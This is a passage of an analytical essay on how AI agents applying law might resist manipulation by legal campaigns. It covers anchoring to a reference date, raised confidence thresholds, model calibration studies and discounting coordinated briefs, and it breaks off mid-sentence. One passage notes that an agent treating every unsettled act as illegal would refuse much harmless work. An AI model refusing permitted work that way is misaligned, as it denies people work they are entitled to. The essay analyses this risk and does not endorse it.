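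The study used 13 cases from the European Court of Human Rights on Article 11 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of assembly. Seven models, counting GPT-5 with low and high reasoning effort as two, read a short summary of the facts from the court's registry, predicted whether the court would find a violation, and wrote out the reasons. The six treatments differed in what else the models received.

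| Treatment | Material besides the facts | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Context | None | 73% |
| Doctrinal Context | An outline of the four-stage legal test | 75% |
| Vector RAG | Passages from the court's own guide to Article 11 | 80% |
| Graph RAG | A structured map of the guide's tests, questions and cases | 87% |
| Vector-Graph RAG-additive | The passages and the map, side by side | 90% |
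| Vector-Graph RAG-fusion | An outline that GPT-5 wrote from both, listing the questions to answer and the precedents to consider | 96% |

Giving the models the doctrine itself made a significant difference, but telling them to follow the legal test did not. A combined score for reasoning quality and use of sources, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 with no material to 0.70 with the merged outline. The effect varied by model. With passages from the guide, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 69% to 100% correct, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort fell from 85% to 54%.

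Thirteen cases is a small sample, and five of the seven models may have been trained on the decisions. Engel and colleagues included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o because their training data ended before any of the 13 decisions. With the merged outline, those two improved from 64% to 85% and from 77% to 100%. But the outlines were prepared by GPT-5, whose training data ran to September 2024, and the court's guide was a 2025 edition. Either could have contained information about the decisions. An anchored version of the experiment would use a guide that predates the first case.

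The models also never faced a party trying to manipulate them, since they read only the registry's summary. So the experiment supports the claim that official doctrine moves models towards the court's results, but it doesn't test whether doctrine would keep them there when a skilled advocate argued for a different result. Suttle and Lillis's AI advocates would be well suited to testing this if the judges in their experiment had a dated guide to consult.

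### Who picks the date

Whoever sets the reference date also chooses which precedents the AI follows. In December 2026, an AI that disregards decisions less than five years old would still treat *Casey* as good law and recognise a constitutional right to abortion, because *Dobbs* overruled it only four and a half years earlier. With a four-year cutoff, it would not. Anyone choosing between four and five years today knows this, and could defend either number with a respectable argument about stability.

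The power to set the reference date can be limited, though not eliminated. Choosing the length of the delay in advance and applying it only to later rulings would help, because nobody would then know which doctrines it will delay. The same length should apply to every question, so that nobody can set a special date for guns or abortion. State tax law suggests that a body voters can remove should make the decision, not the company that trains the model.

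Anchoring also protects whatever earlier campaigns have won. An AI with a reference date in 1950 would have kept assigning children to schools by race. *Plessy* survived for 58 years partly because Southern states kept most black citizens from voting, so its age showed how weak its opponents were, not that it was right. This undercuts the defense that an old doctrine, unlike a new one, has at least survived years of opposition. The protection of earlier wins seems to me a decisive objection to a date that never moves, but a less serious one to a date that moves with a lag, which only postpones the correction.

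Some courts have settled doctrines about how the law should change. Engel and colleagues note that the Strasbourg court treats the Convention as a "living instrument", so that rights can develop over time. An AI that treated the court's 2020 answers as fixed would therefore depart from the court's 2020 doctrine, which allows those answers to change.

### Questions the record does not answer

No record of settled law covers everything, so much depends on the default for questions it leaves open. Under the habeas provision, the state wins when no settled law covers the question. *"Clearly Established Law" in Habeas Review* (2007) discusses *Carey v. Musladin*, a murder case in which the victim's family sat in court wearing buttons with his photograph. The Supreme Court had never ruled on whether spectators' conduct could make a trial unfair, so there was no clearly established law and the prisoner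 lost.

An agent has no such obvious default. If it treats every unsettled act as legal, its principal can get away with anything new enough. If it treats every unsettled act as illegal, it will refuse a lot of harmless work, including much that involves AI, because courts have decided little about AI so far.

A campaign can also present an old question as a new one. Whether Barnett was doing this with the insurance mandate depended on how broadly one read the old cases. An AI that reads settled holdings broadly will apply them to situations the judges never imagined, but if it reads them narrowly, a campaign can avoid them by finding a detail that no earlier case shared. Anchoring does not specify how broadly the AI should read. On unsettled questions, anchoring must be combined with another rule, such as a raised adoption threshold or a referral to a human.

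### Rulings an agent has to obey

The most serious problem with strict anchoring is that ignoring a valid ruling may be illegal. Suppose the Supreme Court forbids a kind of police search, but a police department's AI agent keeps arranging such searches for five years because the old precedent allowed them. The agent would be breaking the law to resist a campaign that may not exist, even though its purpose is to follow the law.

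The natural fix is to add binding rulings from independent courts to the later changes that the AI accepts. A designer could still keep some delay, depending on how each change affects the AI's own conduct.

| Later development | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Statute or constitutional amendment | Adopt when it takes effect |
| Court order addressed to the agent's principal | Obey |
| Binding ruling that forbids or requires an act | Adopt at once |
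| Binding ruling that only permits an act | Wait out the lag if the act could do grave harm |
| Dicta, dissents, articles, rulings from courts with no authority over the principal | Ignore until a binding ruling adopts them |

An agent can usually wait to rely on a new permission, because declining to use one breaks no law, but it must follow a new duty or prohibition immediately. Some rulings create both a permission and a duty. For example, a ruling that lets a president fire a commissioner also obliges the payroll office to stop paying her. The Justice Department's legal opinions are even harder to handle, because they can bind agencies before any court has ruled. An agent that adopted them immediately would have accepted the president's reading of the citizenship clause as soon as the department endorsed it, but one that ignored them would be overruling its own government's lawyers.

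With these exceptions, anchoring now protects against a campaign that has captured the highest court only by delaying some dangerous permissions. It still protects against everything a campaign does before it wins a binding ruling, and it hinders legitimate change very little. During the challenge to the insurance mandate, an agent anchored in this looser way could have read the commerce precedents broadly or narrowly, but it would have had no reason to switch readings halfway through.

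## Demanding more confidence while doctrine is contested

Anchoring gives no answer if the courts had not settled a question by the reference date. The AI then has to estimate the probability that a new doctrine is legitimate, and a campaign can influence that estimate. One defence is to raise the probability threshold for adopting the doctrine while it is contested, without changing the estimate itself. A campaign then needs more evidence to change what the AI does.

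### Signal, threshold and ending condition

The rule needs a signal that doctrine is in transition. Three events could serve:

1. Courts that are free to disagree have given different answers.
2. A higher court has agreed to review the question.
3. Citations of an argument that courts once rejected have suddenly increased.

The first two are public acts of courts, so an AI can check them easily, and a campaign can't produce them with press releases. In the insurance case, courts were divided from December 2010, when a judge in Virginia struck down the mandate after other judges had upheld it. In November 2011, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge.

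A rise in citations might give earlier warning, but the evidence for this is thin. *Hypergraph Change Point Detection using Adapted Cardinality-Based Gadgets* (2024) applied an algorithm to legal citations and found breaks in 1965, 1967, 1988 and 2020. The first two fall on either side of *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which requires police to tell suspects their rights. The researchers link the 1988 break to decisions from 1984 and 1986, which would make it a late warning, and they had trouble explaining 2020. They had also set the algorithm to return the top 5% of dates, so it would have returned four even for an uneventful period. *Multiscale Euclidean Network Trajectories* (2026) found more specific shifts, such as changes in how courts cited police search cases around the late 1980s, early 1990s and early 2000s. Both studies analyzed past records, so until someone shows that citations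 can reveal a change while it is happening, a rise in them should only prompt a closer look.

While the signal lasts, the AI could multiply the harm of wrongful adoption, A, by a fixed factor before computing the threshold A / (A + R). A factor of nine raises a threshold of 0.5 to 0.9. Multiplying A works better than setting a flat threshold of 0.9 because it accounts for which doctrine permits the dangerous act. If the new doctrine forbids a kind of deadly force, the threshold for accepting it rises only from 0.01 to about 0.08. With a flat threshold of 0.9, an armed agent would keep shooting at fleeing burglars until it was 90% confident that the new doctrine applied.

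A raised threshold is useful while courts disagree because estimates of p are probably least reliable on contested questions, which are also the ones that campaigns target. If the estimates were reliable, raising the threshold would count the same doubt twice, since an honest estimate of p is already lower when courts disagree. A raised threshold also helps when a higher court will rule in a few months, since an AI that adopts the doctrine now may soon have to undo its work.

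The signal should end when a court with authority over the AI's principal settles the question. It could also end when the courts that disagreed now agree and two years have passed without a new contrary ruling. More filings in a pending case should not end it. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026), which forecast the outcomes of civil lawsuits from the record at each stage, found that additional filings did not make hard cases clearer. A time limit of perhaps five years would keep the signal from lasting indefinitely.

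### Two rulings or four

Suppose no binding precedent answers a question, and the AI starts with a probability of 0.2 that the proposed change is legitimate, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose each independent ruling for the change triples the odds and each ruling against it divides them by three. After n more rulings for the change than against it, the odds are 0.25 × 3ⁿ, and the probability is odds / (1 + odds).

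| Lead in rulings | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 0.95 |

The change passes a threshold of 0.5 with a lead of two rulings and a threshold of 0.9 with a lead of four. Here, a campaign always needs two more rulings when A is multiplied by nine, because two rulings multiply the odds by nine.

A campaign that wins every case therefore needs four victories instead of two. If each costs $2 million, its bill rises from $4 million to $8 million, which would hardly deter an industry with billions at stake. Most of the protection comes from the cases the campaign loses. We would expect a factor of three if courts accept legitimate changes in three cases out of four and illegitimate ones in one out of four. The campaign's lead of wins over losses then rises and falls like a gambler's winnings, and standard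 formulas give the chance that it ever reaches the required level.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead required | 2 | 4 |
| Average number of rulings before a legitimate change passes | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that an illegitimate change ever passes | 11% | 1.2% |

If courts issue two relevant rulings a year, a genuine reform takes four years on average to be adopted instead of two, but the chance of wrongly adopting a change falls by a factor of nine.

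These figures assume that campaigners cannot choose their judges. If they can bring cases in friendly courts and win 40% of them with an illegitimate argument, the chance that the argument ever passes the lower threshold rises to 44%, and the chance that it passes the higher one rises to 20%. If they win half, the argument will eventually pass any threshold. Rulings that copy one another cause a similar problem, because they are not independent and should not each triple the odds.

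In the insurance case, a prediction of court rulings might have led an agent at the tax authority to stop work in spring 2012. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would probably have kept it working. That would have been the right outcome, but only because the Supreme Court upheld the mandate as a tax in June.

### Higher bars in existing law

Courts have long demanded extra certainty before some kinds of legal change. In 1893 James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, argued in *The Origin and Scope of the American Doctrine of Constitutional Law* that a court should strike down a statute only if the legislature has made a mistake so clear that it leaves no room for rational disagreement. A judge who follows Thayer upholds a statute even when he thinks it is probably unconstitutional. The AI's rule likewise separates what the AI thinks the law probably is from how confident it must be before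 acting on that view.

Thayer's rule protects the legislature's choice, which may be recent, while the AI's rule protects the older doctrine. In the insurance case, both rules would have favoured the mandate. In the school cases, Thayer's rule would have favoured segregation, because the states had enacted it and many respectable lawyers in 1954 thought the Constitution allowed it. Under Thayer's rule, evidence that reasonable people disagree is enough to save a law, so the law's defenders benefit from prolonging the disagreement.

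Under clear-statement rules, courts will not read a statute as having an unusually serious effect unless the legislature said so plainly. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), the Supreme Court let Missouri require its judges to retire at 70 because Congress had not clearly included them in a federal age discrimination law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress before the Environmental Protection Agency could push the country's power generation away from coal.

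Congress can meet such a requirement with one sentence, so the delay need not be long. A designer could copy the requirement by listing grave acts in advance, such as using force or cancelling someone's citizenship, and requiring an explicit holding before the AI treats any of them as newly lawful. The bar would then depend on the act, not on how controversial it is. *West Virginia* is a less safe model because the Court considers a question's political significance, which opponents can increase by campaigning.

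Before overruling a precedent, American courts ask for a "special justification" beyond the belief that the precedent was wrong. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Slaughter*, a law firm's summary, reports that before overruling Humphrey's Executor, the justices considered the quality of its reasoning, its fit with other cases, how workable it was and who had relied on it. They found that every factor favoured overruling. They also said that the Court had applied the precedent only once, to a body that only decided disputes.

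This bar is flexible, and the judges who want the change also decide whether they have met it. An AI's threshold can be stricter because someone else can set it in advance. But an agent that estimates p itself can clear a fixed threshold by being overconfident.

### What a model's confidence is worth

The simplest way to get p is to ask the model how sure it is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were often underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. One test asked them to guess how long a person would live and estimate the chance that the guess was close. For guesses that had to be within a year, the models estimated a 34.2% chance of success, but the true chance was 9.6%. Across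 the whole test, reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.037, against 0.150 for chat models, so the problem may be shrinking.

More accurate models do not necessarily give better probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished questions, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models scored worse than someone would by guessing at random and reporting the actual odds of being right. Molfetta and colleagues also found that models were overconfident when given misleading legal texts, which is the situation a campaign would try to create.

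*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models abstain when the right authority is missing. Each question showed a passage from a US court opinion that cited a case, with the description of that case's holding removed. The model had to choose the holding from five options or answer that none of them fitted. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case. He tested both ordinary language models and "decision models", a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

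| Model | Picks a holding when none is right | Abstains when one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 30.1% | 26.2% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 (decision model) | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |

The first column resembles wrongful adoption and the second wrongful refusal. The ordinary models in the test were cheap and ran on low reasoning settings, so stronger models may do better. Decision models have the advantage of letting their user choose a threshold. Demir also measured the tradeoff between wrong citations and human checks by combining models and counting each wrong citation as k times as bad as an unnecessary human check. A k of 10 corresponds roughly to a threshold of 10/11, or 0.91. At that level, the best policy for most pairs of models cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but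 it sent more than half of the questions to a person.

### Unstable answers

Another possible measure of confidence is how often a model repeats its answer. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals on which the judges had split two to one. They summarised the facts and the best arguments for each side, and asked three models who should win, repeating each question 20 times per model. Although they had set the models to be as deterministic as possible, Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them, only differences in the weight given to each argument.

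A stable answer may still be wrong. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on about nine questions in ten, yet it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Judges had disagreed about every case, so a high score was unlikely. Still, an AI that treated 20 identical answers as near certainty would have greatly overestimated its own reliability.

Newer models can be much steadier. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models repeatedly grade essays from the Thai bar exam. Claude Opus 4.6 gave nearly identical grades each time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro varied somewhat. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 16 models as judges of other models' answers. On a harder test, seven became at least 1.5 times as likely to change their verdict when the order of the answers changed, while Claude Opus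 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro became less likely to do so.

Repetition still helps find fragile answers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to judge nearly 3,000 personal conflicts and then reworded the stories. A model that had wavered on the original was roughly twice as likely to change its verdict on a reworded version. So an AI could reasonably treat wavering as a reason for caution, but should not treat consistency as evidence that it is right.

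Repeating the same prompt also doesn't show how sensitive a model is to wording. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a car's satnav counts as an "accessory". They phrased each question in nine ways, for example by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes" or asking whether the customer was *not* covered. The model reached the same conclusion every time in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Some of the phrasings would confuse people too, and several models were small or had no training in following instructions. But even without the four most troublesome phrasings, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time. A party that can choose the wording could therefore keep changing it until the model gives the answer that party wants.

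The study also shows why the probability a model gives to the word "yes" shouldn't be read as its confidence. On the plainest version of the question, GPT-4's probabilities that the insurance applied ranged from 0 to 1. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, before instruction training, gave probabilities between 0.21 and 0.48, so it could never have passed a threshold of 0.5, let alone 0.9. Purushothama and colleagues avoid treating these numbers as confidence.

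An AI could avoid much of this trouble by using the model only to read each ruling and calculating p outside the model, as in the example with tripled odds. But if the model misreads one ruling in ten as its opposite, each apparent win multiplies the odds by 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3, instead of three. A campaign then needs a lead of five rulings to pass 0.9, and a designer who ignored the misreadings would have the AI adopt the doctrine too early. The starting probability of 0.2 and the factor of three would also need support from past cases, and nobody has estimated either for American doctrine.

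### Disagreement across a panel

Several models can also check one another. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules, such as a duty to "minimize overall threats to humanity". The rules were adapted from the constitution that Anthropic used to train its Claude models. For 20 of them, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85% of the conversations.

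Their measure of disagreement is entropy,

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where P(y) is the share of the panel that gives answer y. With two possible answers and logarithms to base 2, D is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. The measure could serve as a transition signal on questions that no court has reached yet.

They then tried to reduce the disagreement on the five most divisive rules. They told the panel to follow one of 12 methods of interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly, and compared the models' judgments on 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was generally highest, or nearly so, when the models had no method to follow, but which methods reduced it depended on the rule.

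In a second experiment, the researchers rewrote five rules to make them less ambiguous. One model judged the same 5,000 conversations using each of the 12 methods, and the average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Most of the human annotators thought the chosen revisions didn't substantially change the rules' meaning. But one rule went from requiring the AI to "discourage and oppose" torture to only forbidding it to promote or condone torture, and it's easier to agree on whether a reply complies with a weaker rule.

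An agent cannot rewrite the Constitution, but it can choose a method for interpreting it, and that choice can decide the case. Models told to read the old commerce cases narrowly would all have agreed with Barnett, and models told to read them broadly would all have agreed with Balkin. The AI should therefore not lower its confidence threshold because of agreement that its own instructions created. Models may also agree because they learned from similar text. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, pairs of models agreed 70% to 79% of the time, but no model agreed with the courts more than 54% of the time.

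### Manufactured controversy and slow drift

Opponents of a legitimate reform can exploit the raised threshold by keeping the courts divided. The United States has more than 600 federal district judgeships, and if district court rulings counted, a single contrary one would be enough to raise the threshold. Counting only disagreements between appeals courts would be safer. Dissents and political protest should not count. If protest counted, the manifesto against *Brown* could have kept the threshold high for years after a unanimous Supreme Court decision.

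Opponents can also raise the number of rulings a reform needs. In the example, a legitimate reform wins three cases out of four and needs eight rulings on average to pass 0.9. If opponents steer enough cases to friendly judges to cut its success rate to 60%, it will need 20. At two rulings a year, the wait grows from four years to ten. The five-year limit on the signal would shorten the wait, but it would also help a campaign for an illegitimate change, which could wait for the threshold to drop back to 0.5.

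Slow change creates the opposite problem, because the signal may never appear. The courts narrowed Humphrey's Executor gradually. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports one such step in President Trump's first term, when the justices let him fire the head of another independent agency. Yet both lower courts ruled for Slaughter, so their decisions showed no division, and the clearest warning came only when the Supreme Court agreed to review her case.

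As long as a precedent also binds the AI, the missing signal does little harm, because the AI should follow the precedent anyway. But each narrowing step may look like an ordinary application of the old rule. Suppose an AI accepts five steps, each with a 0.8 probability of being legitimate. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five are legitimate is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Each step would pass a threshold of 0.67, but the AI would probably end up applying a doctrine it should have rejected.

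A partial remedy is to measure change from a fixed date instead of from the previous year. If citations of a once-rejected argument grow by 10% a year, they never trigger an alarm set at 50% a year, but after ten years they have grown about 2.6-fold. A fixed-baseline alarm would detect this growth, though it would also go off more often for harmless changes.

### Who benefits, and a bar in both directions

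Raising the threshold only for new doctrine favours whoever gained from the old one. In the school cases, each extra year of waiting would have harmed black children, while white families who wanted segregation would have lost nothing. Like anchoring, the higher threshold would also protect the victories of earlier campaigns. A designer who multiplies A by nine therefore has to show that wrongful adoption is more harmful or more likely during a dispute, a claim that would have been very hard to defend in the case of segregation.

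The alternative is to demand the same confidence in both doctrines. With a bar of 0.9, the AI would rely on the new doctrine only if p were above 0.9 and on the old one only if p were below 0.1. In between, it would do only what both doctrines allow. An armed agent unsure whether the law let it shoot a fleeing burglar would hold its fire, whether the new doctrine was stricter or more permissive than the old one.

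This removes the advantage of the old doctrine but makes it easy to stop the AI from working. In the example, p starts at 0.2, so the AI is only 80% sure of the old doctrine and has to stop relying on it as soon as the signal appears. One ruling against the change would lower p to about 0.08 and let the AI resume, but one later ruling for the change would stop it again. A campaign that could not get its doctrine adopted could still halt a tax collection system for years, which might be its only goal. A bar in both directions therefore makes most sense for acts that nobody can undo, where stopping does little harm by comparison.

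Sometimes no option is allowed under both doctrines. A payroll office must either pay a dismissed commissioner or not, and a school board must send each child to some school. Raising both confidence thresholds to 0.9 leaves the AI without an answer in these cases, even though someone still has to choose.

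## Weighting sources by their independence

The example in which each ruling tripled the odds assumed that every judge decided separately. But judges read each other's opinions, and the briefs they receive often come from lawyers who coordinated. An AI that gives each of these texts full weight will overestimate the support for any argument with a well-organised movement behind it. Weighting sources by their independence corrects this before the AI compares its estimate with a threshold.

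"Independence" has two meanings here. Sources can be independent of each other, which determines whether forty briefs are forty opinions or one. Forty professors at forty universities may owe the government nothing and still count as roughly one source if they all signed a text that one of them wrote. An institution can also be independent of the people with a stake in its decisions, which determines whether a court's ruling reflects the court's own view of the law. A court with nobody to copy from may still lack this second kind of independence if it does whatever the president wants.

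A source's weight as evidence is also separate from its authority. If the Supreme Court rules five to four against the advice of a thousand briefs, its ruling still binds lower courts and officials, so an AI should not count it as one vote among many. The weights matter on questions that no binding ruling has answered, and in the rare cases where people seriously doubt that a body is still a court.

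### What forty briefs are worth

Suppose n sources each estimate how strong a legal argument is, and each makes some error. If the errors all have variance σ² and their average correlation is r, the average of the n estimates has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

With k fully independent sources, it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

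Forty briefs with an average pairwise correlation of r = 0.5 count as 40/20.5, or about 2 independent sources, while five rulings with r = 0.05 count as 5/1.2, or about 4.2.

| Number of sources | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| 40 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

As the number of briefs n grows, the effective number of independent sources k approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between briefs. A campaign whose briefs have a correlation of 0.5 therefore counts as at most two independent sources, however many briefs it pays for.

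The effective number can replace the raw number when calculating odds. Suppose an AI starts with a probability of 0.2 that a change is legitimate, and each independent brief multiplies the odds by 1.2 and each independent ruling by three. Forty briefs at full value would raise the probability to 0.997, but counted as two, they would raise it only to 0.26. The five rulings, counted as 4.2, would raise it to 0.96.

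The same problem limits an argument for trusting majorities. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right about 68% of the time and a majority of 41 about 90%. But if the jurors all follow one of their number in half of all cases (r = 0.5), the majority of 41 is right only about 75% of the time, and adding jurors can't raise this above 80%. Dietrich and List (2004) showed that when jurors all see the same evidence, adding more of them can't overcome the chance that the evidence is misleading. Judges who read the same forty briefs are in a similar position.

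A designer should measure the correlation r between the sources' errors, not between their answers. Judges who apply clear law correctly will all agree, and an AI that mistook this agreement for copying would give the law less weight because it was clear. The designer should estimate r from past questions whose answers are now known, by checking how often the sources were wrong together. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data on split appeals allow a rough estimate for AI models. Independent models as accurate as theirs would have agreed on about half the cases, but the pairs agreed on 70% to 79%, so the correlation between their errors was roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Three such models count as about one and a half independent ones.

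A campaign could also exploit the formula because it describes a plain average, which weights every source equally. If 39 briefs are exact copies and one is independent, the average correlation is 0.95 and the effective number is 1.05. The record contains two opinions, but the copies outweigh the independent brief. To prevent this, the AI should first sort sources into groups and count each group once.

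### Organised briefs at the Supreme Court

Outsiders can advise a court by filing an amicus curiae ("friend of the court") brief. Larsen and Devins (2016) report in *The Amicus Machine* that the US Supreme Court received about 800 of these briefs in a year, an increase of more than 800% since the 1950s. They also report that 98% of its cases attracted at least one brief and that the most prominent attracted more than a hundred. The justices cited amicus briefs in 55% of their signed opinions in 2014–15, though Larsen and Devins concede in a summary for SCOTUSblog that nobody knows for sure whether the briefs change outcomes.

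Larsen and Devins asked 26 specialists, who together had argued over 400 Supreme Court cases, where amicus briefs come from. They found that a small group of elite lawyers recruits many of the filers and coordinates what they write, whereas the traditional account is that interest groups file briefs to lobby the justices. An "amicus wrangler" on a party's legal team looks for suitable filers, such as retired generals or economists, and often pairs them with another Supreme Court specialist. An "amicus whisperer" helps coordinate the message. Alan Gura, who represented the challenger in the 2008 Second Amendment case, coordinated 47 groups and individuals who filed on his client's side.

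Some of the most influential briefs had this kind of origin. In a 2003 case on affirmative action in university admissions, the justices discussed a brief on behalf of military leaders as the "Carter Phillips brief", after a well-known advocate, though his law partner Virginia Seitz was the lawyer of record. In 2015, when the Affordable Care Act came back to the Court, the government had an outside specialist recruit supporters. Chief Justice Roberts cited two of the resulting briefs and apparently relied heavily on one from economists.

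The Court's rules reveal only part of this coordination. Rule 37.6 requires a brief to disclose whether a party's lawyer helped write it and who outside the filing group helped pay for it. The rule does not stop parties from asking for briefs, and a lawyer can recruit a filer and suggest a topic without being disclosed, as long as the lawyer does not help write or pay for the brief. An AI that relied on these disclosures would treat many coordinated briefs as independent.

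Larsen and Devins nevertheless think the system does more good than harm. Specialists appear before the Court repeatedly, so they risk their reputations if they mislead it. They help the justices' clerks spot cases worth hearing, and they give the Court information it needs when it lays down broad rules. Larsen and Devins admit that the arrangement is clubby and favours people who can afford the best advocates, but their defence is still a good reason not to discard coordinated briefs. Kathleen Sullivan, the advocate who coined the term "amicus wrangler", says her team urged its friends to cover specific topics that added something to the case. Such coordination makes the briefs less repetitive.

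An AI should therefore discount the number of briefs but still read what is in them. If a historian's brief contains a document that nobody else found, the AI should consider whether the document is genuine and relevant, regardless of who recruited the historian. The number of briefs matters only as evidence of how many informed people find an argument convincing, and it is weak evidence when a wrangler selected people because they were already convinced. The discount is most useful for models that respond to volume, as some of Suttle and Lillis's AI judges did when one side made more points.

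### Signs that sources are connected

An AI can look for connections in several places, but each can mislead it.

| Sign | Where to look | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Shared funding | Brief disclosures, tax filings, annual reports | Donors can use intermediaries, and one foundation may fund people who disagree |
| Shared authors | Names of lawyers, acknowledgements in articles | Fewer than 100 lawyers dominate Supreme Court practice, and they work for many different clients |
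| Shared wording | Long matching passages | AI can reword a brief in seconds, and lawyers on all sides quote the same statutes |
| Shared citations | Obscure sources, repeated mistakes | Everybody has to cite the leading precedents |

Rare shared features are the best evidence that sources are connected. Two briefs that misquote *Wickard* in the same way are probably related, while a shared citation to the case is weaker evidence. Matching passages can also reveal unlabeled copies, as when Waight and colleagues traced scripted Chinese news far beyond government websites. Wording is becoming less useful as evidence, though, because rewriting a text now takes almost no effort.

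A campaign can also make honest sources look connected. An industry that wanted an AI to ignore its critics could file crude copies of their arguments or make small, well-publicised donations to them. The AI might then merge genuine critics into one group. Requiring more than one sign of a connection before merging sources would make this harder, but the AI would also miss some real coordination.

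A source that speaks against its usual side deserves extra weight. When conservative lawyers who had backed the first challenge to the Affordable Care Act called the 2018 ruling against it ridiculous, their criticism was better evidence that the ruling was wrong than the same criticism from the law's supporters. Judge Hull, a Democratic appointee, voted against the insurance mandate, and her vote was stronger evidence against it than another Republican appointee's would have been. Party is only a rough guide to how a judge thinks, but when two judges are both wrong, they are more likely to be wrong for the same reason if they share a party.

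The discount for coordinated sources is harsher on some legitimate movements than others. The NAACP planned its school cases centrally and openly, so an AI would have counted much of its work as one source. A richer movement can fund ten institutes with different names and directors, which may pass as ten sources. Virginia tried to use the NAACP's organisation against it in 1956. The damage is limited if the AI applies the discount to advocates and not to the judges they persuade, because the rulings that made segregation harder to defend came from courts that had no part in the NAACP's plan.

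### AI-written text as a correlated source

Two law firms with no contact may file similar briefs because both asked the same model. *Superintelligence and Law* warns of a "legal monoculture" in which most legal agents run on a handful of base models and inherit the same values and quirks. One model could help draft a statute and later help a judge interpret it. This is plausible, since in 2023 a Brazilian city passed an ordinance that ChatGPT wrote, and some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

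Such text can also feed back into the record. A model writes a brief, a judge adopts a passage from it, and both documents enter the next model's training data. Suppose 20 texts support an argument. Five are by people working separately, with r = 0.05, and 15 are by one model, with r = 0.9. The human texts count as 4.2 sources and the model's as 1.1, for a total of 5.3. If the next model learns from these 20 and writes 80 more, the raw total rises to 100, but the effective number stays at 5.3. Even 5.3 is too high, because the calculation treats the models' texts as independent of the human ones they learned from.

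If an AI runs on the same model that wrote a brief in this record, its agreement with that brief is weak confirmation. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models tend to rate their own writing above other text that human raters consider equally good. A judgment from a different developer's model would be better, though the correlations between models suggest that it would not be fully independent either.

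It is hard to know which texts an AI wrote, because detectors make mistakes and most legal writing will soon mix human and AI text. A designer could ask courts to require disclosure, or treat all texts written after a certain date as possibly not independent of one another, which is a mild form of anchoring. None of this affects a ruling's authority. An opinion drafted by a model and signed by a judge still binds the parties, but it is weaker evidence that another court will agree.

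### Measuring a court's independence

Political scientists have tried to measure how independent courts are of governments. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts on each country to rate, from "always" to "never", how often its high court merely follows the government's wishes in cases the government cares about, regardless of what the judges sincerely think the law is. V-Dem usually aims for at least five experts for each country and question. It combines their answers using a statistical model that accounts for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are, and it publishes the uncertainty along with the score. Separate questions cover the lower courts and whether the government obeys rulings.

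Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton took another approach in *A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (2015). They treated independence as a hidden quantity that existing measures capture imperfectly, and combined eight of those measures into one score from 0 to 1 for each country and year. Because the measures have gaps and errors, the model also uses each year's estimate to inform the next. This helps when data are missing, but it can hide a sudden change. Under a much simpler rating that averages last year's score with this year's evidence, a court whose independence fell overnight from 0.9 to 0.3 would score 0.6 in the first year, 0.45 in the second and 0.38 in the third. An AI that distrusts courts scoring below 0.5 wouldn't start distrusting this one until the second year.

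A low score should reduce the weight of only some rulings. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an independent court accepts legitimate changes three times out of four and illegitimate ones once out of four, while a captured court always gives the government what it wants. If c is the probability that the court is captured, a ruling for a change the government wants multiplies the odds by

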